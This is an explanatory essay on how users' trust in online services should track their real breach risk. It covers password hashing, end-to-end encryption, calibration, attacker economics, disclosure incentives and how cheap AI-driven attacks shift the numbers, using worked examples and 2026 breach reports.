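# Matching Users' Trust in Online Services to Their Actual Security as Attacks Get Cheaper

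## What it means to trust a service the right amount

Here, a service is any online platform that holds data for its users, from a bank to a discussion forum. Users can rarely inspect how a service protects their data. A breach occurs when someone obtains that data without permission. Researchers study how closely people's confidence in a service matches the real chance of a breach, and whether anything the service tells them makes the match closer.

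A traveller wants to store a scan of her passport, several years of private messages and a folder of holiday photos. She could put everything in the cloud account that came with her phone, or she could email the scan to herself, keep the messages in whichever app her friends use, and leave the photos on the phone. Each choice involves guessing how likely a breach is and how much harm it would do. A leaked beach photo probably wouldn't matter much to her. A leaked passport scan can help a fraudster until the passport expires, and leaked messages expose her friends as well as her.

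### What a service holds and what a breach exposes

Almost every service holds account details, such as a name, an email address and often a phone number. It also holds whatever its users upload, records of when they uploaded it, and something to check their passwords against, usually a hash. In November 2026, attackers breached Todoist, a to-do list app, and obtained email addresses and legacy password hashes for about 6% of users (Abdullahi, 2026, *Todoist Breach Exposes Legacy Password Hashes*).

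A hash is the output of a calculation that is easy to run on a password and impractical to reverse. The service stores only the hash, and at each login it hashes what the user typed and compares the two. A thief who copies the file doesn't get the passwords, but he can hash likely ones and look for matches. To slow this guessing, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US standards agency NIST, requires services to add a salt, a random value for each account, so that two people with the same password have different hashes and the thief has to attack them separately. Services must also use a scheme with an adjustable cost factor, which slows down every calculation. At ten billion guesses a second against an old, fast hash, a thief could try a billion likely passwords in a tenth of a second. At ten thousand a second, he would need about 28 hours for each account.

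Weak password hashes stay dangerous for a long time. In November 2026, 7.2 million pairs of email addresses and passwords from a 2013 breach of YouHack, a cybercrime forum, resurfaced online, according to TechRadar's *A 2013 hack of a Russian cybercrime forum*. The forum had protected the passwords with MD5, an old, fast hash. Anyone who still used the same password elsewhere was at risk thirteen years later.

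Hashing works for passwords because a service never needs to recover them, but the traveller needs her passport scan back, so the service must either store it in a form its systems can read or leave the keys with her. If the service can read the scan, someone can trick it into handing the scan over. The digital bank Revolut gave passport copies, verification selfies and full transaction histories to a person posing as a government agency, according to customer notices described in International Cyber Digest's *Revolut gave away customers' data* (2026). The request came from an unauthorised account on a genuine government domain and passed the technical checks, so the impostor did not need to break any encryption.

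End-to-end encryption closes that route because only the users hold the keys. A thief who copies the server gets scrambled data, and a deceived employee has nothing readable to send. But coverage can vary widely within a single account, as Apple's *iCloud data security overview* shows. By default, Apple encrypts 15 categories of data end to end, including health data and saved passwords, but it holds the keys to photos, notes, files in iCloud Drive and device backups. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, raises the number to 25, including those four, but still leaves out mail, contacts and calendars. Messages are end-to-end encrypted by default, but turning on iCloud Backup puts a copy of the message key in a backup that Apple can open. On the default settings, Apple can therefore read the traveller's photos and passport scan, and whether it can read her messages depends on whether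 iCloud Backup is on, which she may never have thought about.

The drawback of this protection is that Apple cannot restore end-to-end encrypted data for a user who has lost her devices, passcode and recovery methods. Some metadata, such as the time a file was last changed, stays under Apple's keys even with the optional setting on. Encryption also does little against an intruder who logs in as a legitimate user. In June 2026, an intruder used a hijacked account to get into Tchap, the French government's messenger. *France's sovereign messenger Tchap hit by account breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials told the press only public rooms were exposed, while a hacker claimed 73,000 accounts.

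Firms the traveller never chose will hold some of her data. IDScan checks identity documents for entertainment venues, car rental firms and cannabis shops. Staff scan a customer's licence at the door, and the scan goes to IDScan's cloud. The company told state authorities that hackers had stolen at least 13 to 15 million licences, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). The people selling the data advertised 153 million. The company's figure is a provisional minimum and the sellers had a reason to exaggerate, so the true number is uncertain by a factor of about ten.

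### Over-trust and under-trust

The vocabulary for matching trust to risk comes from research on machines such as autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that research, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. It leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Under-trust, which the paper calls distrust, falls short of the system's capabilities. It leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

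For an online service, the relevant capability is keeping data away from people who should not have it. A person's trust is calibrated if, for example, events to which she gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. Over-trust exposes people to preventable harm, and under-trust deprives them of the benefits of a system that deserved their confidence (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026, *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*). The traveller over-trusts if she leaves the passport scan for years in an old mailbox with a reused password. She under-trusts if she refuses all online storage and loses the only copy of her photos along with her phone. Discussions of security tend to focus on over-trust and give less attention to losses like this one.

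Lee and See's account also separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A person may distrust her bank's app but use it anyway because the branch has closed, so her continued use proves little about what she believes. Lee and See distinguish trust in a whole system from trust in its parts, a distinction they call functional specificity. In the iCloud example, "I trust Apple with my data" is too coarse a judgement, because the right level of trust differs between saved passwords, messages and photos.

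### Calibration and discrimination

A person can be calibrated and still choose badly. Suppose ten services have a 1% yearly chance of a breach and ten have a 9% chance. Someone who gives every one of them 5% is right on average. But she has no idea which are which, so she chooses where to store her passport scan by convenience, and half the time ends up with nine times the risk she could have had. She lacks discrimination, the ability to tell safer services from less safe ones, which Lee and See call resolution. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point about language models in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discriminative power.

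The Brier score, the standard measure of probability forecasts, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a breach as 1 and no breach as 0. Lower scores are better. If half the services have a 1% chance of a breach and half have a 9% chance, then over many years someone who forecasts 5% for every service would score 0.0475, and someone who knows each service's actual chance would score 0.0459. The scores are close because breaches are rare, even though only the second person could tell the traveller which services are safer for storing the scan.

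Training can also improve people's calibration without making them better at telling cases apart. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their answers were at or below 10% or at or above 90%. One group practised with an AI that displayed cautious probabilities. When tested later without it, they gave less extreme answers and their calibration error fell by about a third, but they improved no more than the other groups at telling the two kinds of cell apart. Half of the images showed cancer, so the task was very different from judging rare breaches, but the result suggests that a general message such as "be less sure" may correct people's overall level of confidence without helping them choose better.

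A user who cannot tell which services are more secure can lower her risk only by giving up many that would have served her well. Yona and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. The model's confidence was well calibrated but only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it had to discard 52% of its correct ones.

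### What a trust score can measure

To show that users over-trust a service, researchers have to measure that trust and compare it with a standard. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to set cut-offs for an existing questionnaire. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 to 5 about a system's competence, goodwill and risks, and the legal and technical safeguards around it. Two samples, of 711 and 227 people, watched a short video about facial recognition, for policing in one study and for payments in the other. They then filled in the questionnaire and picked one of seven phrases, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it". The researchers merged phrases whose scores they could not tell apart and set boundaries between the rest. An average of 2.30 or less counts as under-trust,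 2.31 to 3.60 as adequate, and 3.61 or more as over-trust.

The scale quickly measures how people are disposed towards a technology before they use it, and it allows comparisons between groups. It cannot show that anyone's trust is wrong, because the researchers never measured how well either facial recognition system worked, and the label "over-trust" follows from a prior decision that complete trust is too much. Two people who score 3.7 would land in the same category even if one was thinking of a well-run bank and the other of a neglected forum. The researchers caution that the ranges are not normative and rest on two similar technologies. They also describe over-trust and under-trust as "poor resolution", which Lee and See would call poor calibration. Lee and See's usage is more helpful because it separates having the wrong overall level of trust from failing to tell systems apart.

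Comparing a user's trust with a separate measure of the system can mislead if the two use different scales. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that compares a user's trust score with an AI system's capability score. Every session in its logs started in "under-trust", before the user had exchanged any messages, because the scales did not match.

### How small risks add up

Breaches are a firmer measure than a questionnaire because they either happen or do not, but people have to consider them over the right span of time. The baseline risk is the yearly chance of a breach at a typical service, before anything is known about the particular one. If that chance is p and the years are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over ten years, this is about 18% if p is 2% and about 40% if p is 5%. The same formula works across services. A person with accounts at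 twenty services, each with a 2% yearly risk, has about a 33% chance of at least one breach in a single year and more than a 98% chance over ten years. These percentages are illustrative, and with attacks rising in 2026, a rate taken from earlier years may be too low.

Treating breaches as independent is only an approximation, because services share suppliers. eSecurity Planet's *Flight Centre Data Breach* (2026) describes how customer names and some passport details leaked through a travel company's outside booking provider. Shared weaknesses make breaches more likely to happen together. In the extreme case, where twenty services each have a 2% yearly chance of a breach but all depend on one supplier and can fail only through it, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 2% instead of 33%, but that breach hits all twenty. The simple formula also ignores differences between services.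 If half have a 1% yearly chance of a breach and half have 9%, the average is 5%, but the ten-year chance for a service picked at random is about 35%, slightly below the 40% that the formula gives. The ten-year chance is about 10% for the safer half and about 61% for the riskier half.

The same arithmetic shows why users learn so little about a service's security from experience. A service with a 2% chance of a breach each year has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a service with a 5% chance each year still has a 60% chance. Someone who began with even odds between the two and then saw ten years without a breach should move only to about 58% in favour of the safer one. Unlike an operator in a paper mill, who sees the controller perform every hour, the traveller sees almost no evidence of a service's security until a letter arrives about a breach.

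In the meantime people judge by whatever cues they have. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed people at a German university that offered its own branded chatbot, built on a bought-in language model. The 116 respondents who regularly used both this chatbot and ChatGPT reported trusting the university's version more and feeling that it gave them more privacy. Some of that extra trust may be warranted, since the university kept chats out of model training, but the survey could not separate this from the effect of a familiar logo.

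### What services tell their users

A security disclosure is anything a service tells users about its security. The main kinds arrive at different moments and bear on different decisions.

| Disclosure | When users meet it | Decision it should inform |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | At the moment of a risky action | Whether to go ahead |
| Privacy or security policy | At sign-up, or on request | Which data to hand over, and on what settings |
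| Label: a short summary in a standard format | While comparing products | Which service to choose |
| Breach notice: a message saying that a person's data was exposed, often required by law | After a breach | What to repair: passwords, documents, bank accounts |
| Public statement | At any time, often after bad news | Whether to stay, and how much to leave there |

A label can help only by improving discrimination between services, because a label that is the same on every product gives users no reason to prefer one. A public statement that any service may be breached may improve calibration by bringing a confident user's estimate closer to the truth, but it will not help her decide where to store a passport scan. Apple's table of data categories is more useful for that decision because it lists which kinds of data the company can read.

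A breach notice is needed mainly for the steps that only the user can take. NIST requires a service to force a password change when there is evidence of compromise, so the service can deal with its own login. But only the user can change the same password on other sites where she reused it, or replace a stolen document, and she has to receive the notice to know to do so. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reported that IDScan posted a notice on its website on 4 September 2026 with an instruction to search engines not to list the page. Most of the people whose licences it held had no account with the company and no reason to look there.

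## Theory: whom attackers choose, what to store, and how to read a service's statement

The likelihood of a breach depends partly on how many attackers try, and most try only where they expect to make money. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) used that idea to explain why few people were harmed despite poor password habits. A survey of the time found that 90% of people shared passwords between accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet on the estimates they cite, fewer than 5% of users a year had an account hijacked. If attackers always found the weakest point in a person's defences, far more people should have been harmed.

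The usual picture has one attacker probing one user until something gives. Florêncio and Herley, who both worked at Microsoft, point out that two billion internet users could not each have had such an attacker. Criminals who want money try the same trick on thousands or millions of people at once. Their profit from a campaign is:

(chance that the bank or other service fails to stop the theft) × (total, over everyone they try, of the chance that the person succumbs × what they gain from that person) − (cost of the campaign)

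The attacker goes ahead only if the result is above zero. He cannot tell beforehand who is careless, so he pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones.

A bank customer who has $100 in her account and uses her dog's name as the password can be safe because too few other people are careless in the same way. Suppose, as Florêncio and Herley do, that 1% of customers choose such a password, that a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. Then one customer in a million yields $100, so each attempt is worth a hundredth of a cent on average. If a hundred attackers try this, they all get into the same accounts and share the money, so each expects a hundredth of that. Customers with better passwords make the campaign unprofitable, which protects the dog owner without any effort of her own. She would lose that protection if a program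 could read social media pages well enough to find the dog's name for half of all customers and the username for half, because each attempt would then be worth 25 cents.

Florêncio and Herley's model covers strangers who want money, and leaves out attackers who know the victim, who want revenge or attention, or who pursue one person for reasons of their own. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a history made up mostly of ordinary crimes is a poor guide to what a state would do, because ordinary criminals avoid costly targets and cost hardly matters to a state. Being unprofitable to attack doesn't protect a dissident whose messages interest a government.

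### What happens as attacks get cheaper

The same calculation works for whole services. Attack cost means what an attacker spends, in money and labour, on one attempt against one service. Suppose an attempt succeeds 8% of the time against each of three invented services: a payment firm whose data would bring a thief $2,000, an online shop worth $300 and a hobby forum worth $40. An attempt then brings in an average of $160, $24 and $3.20 respectively. The table shows these averages after subtracting the attack cost.

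| Attack cost | Payment firm | Online shop | Hobby forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | −$340 | −$476 | −$496.80 |
| $100 | $60 | −$76 | −$96.80 |
| $4 | $156 | $20 | −$0.80 |
| $2 | $158 | $22 | $1.20 |

When an attack costs $500, none of the three services is worth attacking for profit. At $100 the payment firm becomes worth attacking, and at $4 the shop does too, while an attack on the forum would still lose 80 cents on average. At $2 all three are worth attacking. The smallest prize worth pursuing is the attack cost divided by the success rate, so it falls from $6,250 when an attack costs $500 to $25 when it costs $2. The forum's defences are the same in every row of the table. Its administrators could have pointed to years without a breach, but members who relied on that record would have been relying on attacks staying expensive. These amounts are illustrative; the records of attacks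 include measured costs per breach.

Even at $2, the payment firm offers by far the best return, but competition is one reason an attacker might choose the forum instead. If seven attackers run the same tools against the payment firm, they all get in or all fail, and they split the takings, so each expects about $23 before costs. An eighth would do slightly better as the shop's only attacker.

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives the same condition from the defender's side. An attack stops being profitable once the chance of blocking it reaches 1 − (attack cost ÷ gain). When an attack costs $100, the shop has to block two-thirds of attempts. At $2, it has to block 99.3%. The forum blocks 92%, which was enough when an attack cost $4 and it needed to block 90%. At $2, it needs to block 95%, so 92% is too low.

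Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many organisations have had weak defences, and that most escaped serious harm because skilled attackers were scarce. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. A year without a serious attack gave managers no reason to raise the next year's budget. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end the scarcity by running attacks with little supervision and by coaching people who lack the skills. They also expect it to make attackers harder to trace, which would weaken the deterrent of arrest.

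Much of the protection small services used to have came from the fixed costs of an attack. An attacker has to understand a program and find a flaw in it whether it has a thousand users or a million. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing an exploit. A program with 10,000 users may well be cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper, so attackers went for the popular one. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same argument about small and poorly maintained software, which it describes as a large set of targets that were previously uneconomical to attack.

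Carlini and colleagues estimated part of that fixed cost. They spent $270 having a language model check the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of them with serious flaws. That is $90 per serious flaw, not counting the human time spent checking. They judged that too expensive for a criminal in May 2025 because such small targets would yield so little, but expected the same work to become profitable as prices fell. Much stronger models have since replaced the one they used.

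Cheap attacks may also hit large services, though. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models two effects of AI on criminals. First, AI may increase both the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. These multiply, so twice as many attackers each making three times as many attempts would produce six times the attacks. Second, AI may let people who used to attack small firms take on larger and better-defended ones. In the example, that would put the success rate at the payment firm above 8%. A user who moves her data from a forum to a very large service to avoid cheap attacks may therefore gain less than she hopes.

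Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Murphy and Stone accept that this will help the big technology companies, but doubt that it will help organisations that don't install the updates they already have, since those tend to spend more only after a successful attack. The doubt seems fair for the hobby forum, whose administrators would have to cut the success rate from 8% to under 5% to be safe at $2. It is less convincing for a small service that rents its software from a large company that fixes the flaws for it.

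### What stolen messages are worth

In the example, the forum is worth only $40 because a thief can do little with hobbyists' private messages. Florêncio and Herley likewise thought that a few hijacked mailboxes would lead to a bank account and the rest were close to worthless. According to CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* (2026), most stolen data has gone largely unexploited because it is hard to profit from. Profiting from it would have required someone to read it.

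Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could do the reading, using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company, which have long been open to researchers. When they asked a model to describe everyone each employee wrote to, it inferred that one trader was having an affair with a colleague. It identified his wife from their messages about groceries and errands, and the colleague from flirtatious emails and plans to meet. A keyword search would have had trouble finding this, because the inference depends on comparing many messages. Processing all the emails cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee.

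Simpler searches cost less. Cheap models found more than 600 passwords in the emails for $60 to $100, and over 95% of what they flagged was correct. A conventional tool found about 300 for $1.50, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. When the researchers translated a sample of messages into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords, while the model's count changed by at most 6%. Cheap models therefore remove a protection that people writing in those languages probably didn't know they had. The researchers warn against giving much weight to the exact counts, because the emails are more than twenty years old and people now send fewer passwords by email.

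Cheaper reading can change which services are worth attacking. Suppose the forum has 500 members, and one of them has written something that would bring a blackmailer $1,000. At $20 a member, reading everything costs $10,000 and loses money. If the price falls a hundredfold, reading costs $100, and the forum's value to a thief rises from $40 to $940. At a success rate of 8%, an attempt is then worth about $75. A fall that large is plausible. Carlini and colleagues found that a small model was over a hundred times cheaper than the original GPT-4 had been at launch, and better at spotting passwords. This estimate leaves out the work of threatening the victim and collecting the money, which would lower the return. But blackmail victims have no protection like that of bank customers, whose bank can often stop or refund a fraudulent payment.

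Models can extract personal information from photos in the same way. Given 540 pictures that one of the researchers had taken on his phone in a year, the models recovered relatives' identities, dates of birth and addresses, and medical details from a scanned invoice. The traveller in the earlier example may be right that one leaked beach photo would hardly matter, but a leak of her whole folder could reveal this kind of information.

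### What to store

Storing something online is worth it when the benefit exceeds the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm. The benefit is what the online copy gives the user beyond the next-best option, such as a copy on her own laptop. The chance of a leak is the chance of a breach times the chance that the intruder then gets something readable, and end-to-end encryption lowers the latter. The harm includes harm to other people.

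She rarely knows the chance of a leak, but she can divide the benefit by the harm to find the chance at which she would change her mind. The dollar values below are invented, and the chances are per year.

| Item | Benefit of a year's storage | Harm if it leaks | Break-even chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photos | $20 | $50 | 40% |
| Messages, counting harm to her alone | $30 | $100 | 30% |
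| Messages, also counting $50 of harm to each of 30 friends | $30 | $1,600 | 1.9% |
| Tax records | $20 | $600 | 3.3% |
| Passport scan, kept all year | $10 | $600 | 1.7% |
| Passport scan, kept for a one-month trip | $10 | $600 | 20% |

If the yearly chance of a leak rises from 2% to 5%, only her decision about the tax records changes. At either figure, she should keep the photos online and take the passport scan down after the trip. A public statement that breaches have become more likely can therefore be true and widely believed but still change few sensible decisions. It matters for items whose break-even chance lies between the old risk and the new one.

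Suppose instead that she knows the average risk is 5% but not whether this service's risk is 1% or 9%. The expected harm from storing the tax records is $30, more than the $20 benefit, so she doesn't store them. If she could find out the service's actual risk, she would store them at 1% and come out $14 ahead, and at 9% she would keep them off and lose nothing. If the two risks are equally likely, finding out is worth $7 a year to her.

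Leaks are irreversible, so she has reason to wait when the risk is unclear. She can upload the tax records next year if she learns something reassuring, but she cannot retrieve a copy that a thief already has. The total risk also grows while a forgotten file stays online. At a 2% yearly risk, a passport scan left online for a month costs her an expected $1, and one left for ten years costs about $110, or somewhat less if a thief can do little with it near its expiry date. Deleting the scan stops the risk from growing, provided the service removes its copies.

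The two rows for messages differ only in whether she counts her friends' losses. Her friends never agreed to have their half of the conversation kept in her mailbox, and if she leaves their losses out, she will store far too much. Companies have an incentive to do the same. Murphy and Stone note that a firm is rarely liable for the losses a breach causes the people in its records, so it may rationally leave those losses out of its security budget.

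Judging each message separately can also mislead her. At Enron, no single email about groceries would have failed the test, and the harm came from reading such emails together with the others. So she needs to apply the rule now and then to the whole mailbox, asking what a patient reader could work out from it. Some harms, such as an abusive former partner learning a new address, have no sensible price. For those, she can ask whether any convenience would make even a 2% chance acceptable, and keep the information off the service if none would.

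### When ignoring security advice makes sense

Precautions also take effort. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who ignore security advice are often making a rational choice. Advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is less than the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the harm. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours sorting it out, the average loss is six minutes per user per year, or just under a second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow uses up more of people's time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

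Herley applied this to phishing, in which criminals use a fake website or message to get someone's password. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year, and if each lost ten hours, the average loss across all users was 2.2 minutes. Someone who spent a minute a day inspecting web addresses would give up 365 minutes a year to save 2.2. Counting money hardly changed the result, because American banks generally refunded the losses, and direct losses from phishing came to about 33 cents per adult online. Herley wrote that much security advice does some good, and he did not conclude that people should ignore all of it. He objected that experts treat users' time as free and rarely know how many people each attack harms.

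Cheap attacks raise the share of users who fall victim, but the argument still holds after a large rise. If 10% of users fall victim each year, advice can take up to ten seconds a day and still be worth following. A minute a day would be worthwhile only if 61% of users fell victim every year. One-off precautions become worthwhile at much lower rates. Spending half an hour clearing old documents out of a mailbox, with an effect that lasts ten years, averages three minutes a year. At Herley's phishing rate, that is a waste of time even if it prevents all the harm. At 1% it breaks even if it halves the harm, and at 3% it is clearly worth doing.

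The size of the harm matters as much as how often it happens, and attackers' ability to profit from private messages weakens Herley's argument more than the rise in attacks does. His victims lost a few hours and got their money back, but a leaked conversation can't be made private again. If recovering from blackmail or a stolen identity takes 100 hours, spending a minute a day on security is worth the time once 6% of users a year fall victim, assuming the minute prevents all of it.

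His argument is also in tension with the free ride that protected the dog owner. Each forum member can reasonably decide that a stronger password isn't worth the effort. But the share of attempts that succeed depends on what all the members do, and if that share stays at 8% when the attack cost falls to $2, the forum becomes a target and every member's account faces attack. That is a reason for the service to protect accounts itself, with login checks and rules that apply to all of them, and ask less of its users.

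### Why good security is hard to sell

A service could also compete by being safer, if users could see that it was. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson explained why this often fails, using the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car, and once buyers notice that they are getting only lemons, the price falls to $1,000.

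The same thing happens to protection in online services. Suppose protecting each user well costs a service $3 a year, and each user would pay up to $8 a year for it. If users believe that half of all services provide this protection but cannot tell which, they will pay up to $4 extra for any service. A service that skips the protection collects the $4 and saves the $3. As more services do this, users stop expecting protection and stop paying for it, even though any price between $3 and $8 would have left both sides better off.

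Buyers might turn to independent evaluators, but it matters who pays them. Anderson compares the American government's early scheme, in which the government evaluated products it meant to use itself, with the later international Common Criteria, under which the vendor pays a commercial laboratory. The vendor can shop around for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases, and the Common Criteria approach had not proved satisfactory in any of them. Liability can work better than certificates. When customers disputed cash-machine withdrawals, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer. The American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security.

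Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, objects that the lemons story assumes sellers know more than they do. A car dealer knows which car has the bad gearbox, but a company often has little idea how secure its own product is, because security is very hard to test. The 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, as Murphy and Stone recount it, fits both accounts. Managers knew that their process for installing security updates was poor, because an internal audit had found eight deficiencies in it years before attackers took records on about 148 million Americans. But they did not know that one old application was still running flawed software, and they took 76 days to notice the intruders. Equifax could therefore have told users about the audit but not about the application.

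### Whether silence is bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached a more hopeful result for markets in which sellers can prove what they know. If five services have yearly breach risks of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and all of them stay silent, users assume the average, 6%. The two safest services then gain by publishing proof of their figures. The remaining three average 8%, so the one at 6% gains by publishing too. The last two average 9%, so the one at 8% also publishes. Only the worst stays silent, and users who follow the logic can treat its silence as proof of a 10% risk. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for online services, no law would have to force them to describe their security.

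It requires sellers to know their own quality, which Grigg doubts. Suppose 20 services in 100 are weak and 80 are strong, but only half of the strong ones know that they are and can prove it. Those 40 say so, and the other 40 stay silent along with the 20 weak ones, so a silent service has a 33% chance of being weak, up from 20%. If only a quarter of the strong services can prove their strength, the chance is 25%, and users learn almost nothing from a service's silence.

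The result also assumes that services can prove what they disclose and lose nothing by disclosing it. A weak service can claim to take security seriously as easily as a strong one. Details that would be harder to fake, such as which systems are old and awaiting replacement, may help an attacker or a claimant's lawyer, so a strong service can have good reasons to withhold them. Users also have to notice when something is missing and think worse of the service because of it, which experimenters have tested in the laboratory. Finally, users have to judge services by the same standard. Someone who fears a lost password and someone who fears a government request would rank the same services differently, so the safest service for one may have no advantage to disclose to the other.

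Laws that require breach notices partly solve this problem because the service can no longer choose whether to disclose a breach. A user who receives a notice then has to decide how much less to trust the service.

### How far a breach should lower trust

Suppose 20% of services are weak and the rest are strong, and each year 20% of the weak services and 4% of the strong ones announce a breach. Out of 1,000 services, 40 of the 200 weak ones and 32 of the 800 strong ones would announce a breach, so 40 of the 72 announcements, or 56%, would come from weak services. A user who thought a service was 20% likely to be weak should raise that estimate to 56% after it announces a breach.

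Breach announcements can become more common and still be equally strong evidence that a service is weak. If attacks increase until 60% of weak services and 12% of strong ones announce a breach each year, the counts are 120 and 96. That is three times as many announcements as at the start, but the share from weak services is still 56%. If the rates instead rise to 40% and 20%, the counts are 80 and 160. Only a third of the announcements then come from weak services, so each one is weaker evidence.

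The odds that the service is weak start at 1 to 4, and a breach multiplies them by the ratio between the two rates. Rates of 20% and 4% have a ratio of 5, as do rates of 60% and 12%, so both pairs give odds of 5 to 4. Rates of 40% and 20% have a ratio of only 2, which gives odds of 2 to 4. The table also shows the resulting risk for next year, assuming that the service carries on as it was.

| Yearly breach announcements, weak and strong services | Chance that a breached service is weak | Next year's risk at a typical service | Next year's risk at the breached service |
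|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 4% | 56% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| 40% and 20% | 33% | 24% | 26.7% |
| 60% and 12% | 56% | 21.6% | 38.7% |

Under the storage rule, someone about to upload tax records with a potential harm of $600 would save about $34 a year by choosing a typical service over the breached one in the first row, $16 over the one in the second and $102 over the one in the third. Her choice doesn't affect records that have already leaked. Murphy and Stone observe that breached firms tend to increase their security spending, which would reduce these savings.

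Whether a rising baseline makes breaches less informative depends on which services suffer the extra breaches. If the breaches come through a supplier that weak and strong services share, both groups are affected equally. Adding 16 points to each of the original rates gives 36% for weak services and 20% for strong ones, and the chance that a breached service is weak drops to 31%. If the extra attacks are cheap automated attempts at flaws that careful services have already fixed, they mostly affect weak services. With rates of 60% for weak services and 6% for strong ones, the chance is 71%, so a breach is stronger evidence of weakness than it was before attacks got cheap. Murphy and Stone's account of neglected organisations losing their obscurity suggests this second case. AI that breaks into well-run services would instead make a breach weaker evidence of poor security.

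More attempts of the same kind, spread evenly, have an effect somewhere in between. If every service faces three times as many independent attempts, the breach rates of weak and strong services become about 49% and 12%, and a breached service is 51% likely to be weak. With ten times as many attempts, the rates are about 89% and 34%, and a breached service is 40% likely to be weak. This likelihood falls because the weak services' rate cannot exceed 100%, while the strong services' rate keeps rising. With ten times as many attempts, a year without a breach is also stronger evidence than a breach. It cuts the chance that a service is weak from 20% to about 4%, compared with 17% at the original rates.

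Users see only the breaches that services announce, and a weak service may never notice that someone broke in. If weak services detect and announce only half of the breaches in the original example, their announced rate falls to 10%, and a service that announces a breach is 38% likely to be weak. If they announce only a fifth, their announced rate equals that of the strong services, and an announcement tells users nothing about quality. Punishing every announcement equally would then drive users away from services that look for intruders and towards those that don't.

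The details in a breach notice can help users judge a service's security even when the breach itself doesn't. Suppose a notice reveals that the service protected passwords with an old, fast hash, and that this is three times as common among breached weak services as among breached strong ones. Odds of 5 to 4 that the service is weak then become 15 to 4, or a 79% chance. Even where breaches are so common that the odds start at 2 to 4, this detail raises them to 6 to 4, or 60%.

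A service that has just had a breach gains if users believe that everyone is being breached, because that would put it in the second row of the table. Weak services can make this excuse as easily as strong ones, so it should not change how much users trust the service. Warning users beforehand that a breach was possible would not show that the service was strong either, since a weak service can easily give the same warning. A weak service would find it harder to copy a specific commitment that users can later check against the breach notice, such as which data it cannot read and how soon it deletes the rest.

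## Records of attacks: how far the risk has risen

The invented attacker in the previous section paid $4 per attempt and succeeded 8% of the time, and a real attacker has since come close to both figures. On 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking criminal began using AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched through control panels that the criminal had left open on the web. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, according to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Fagerland estimated that the AI usage cost roughly $5,000.

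### What a break-in costs

That comes to about $4 an attempt and $50 a success. In the threshold model, counting only AI costs, a shop was therefore worth attacking if a thief expected a successful attack to bring in more than $50. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) puts the cost at about $5 per attack project, which is consistent with Fagerland's total.

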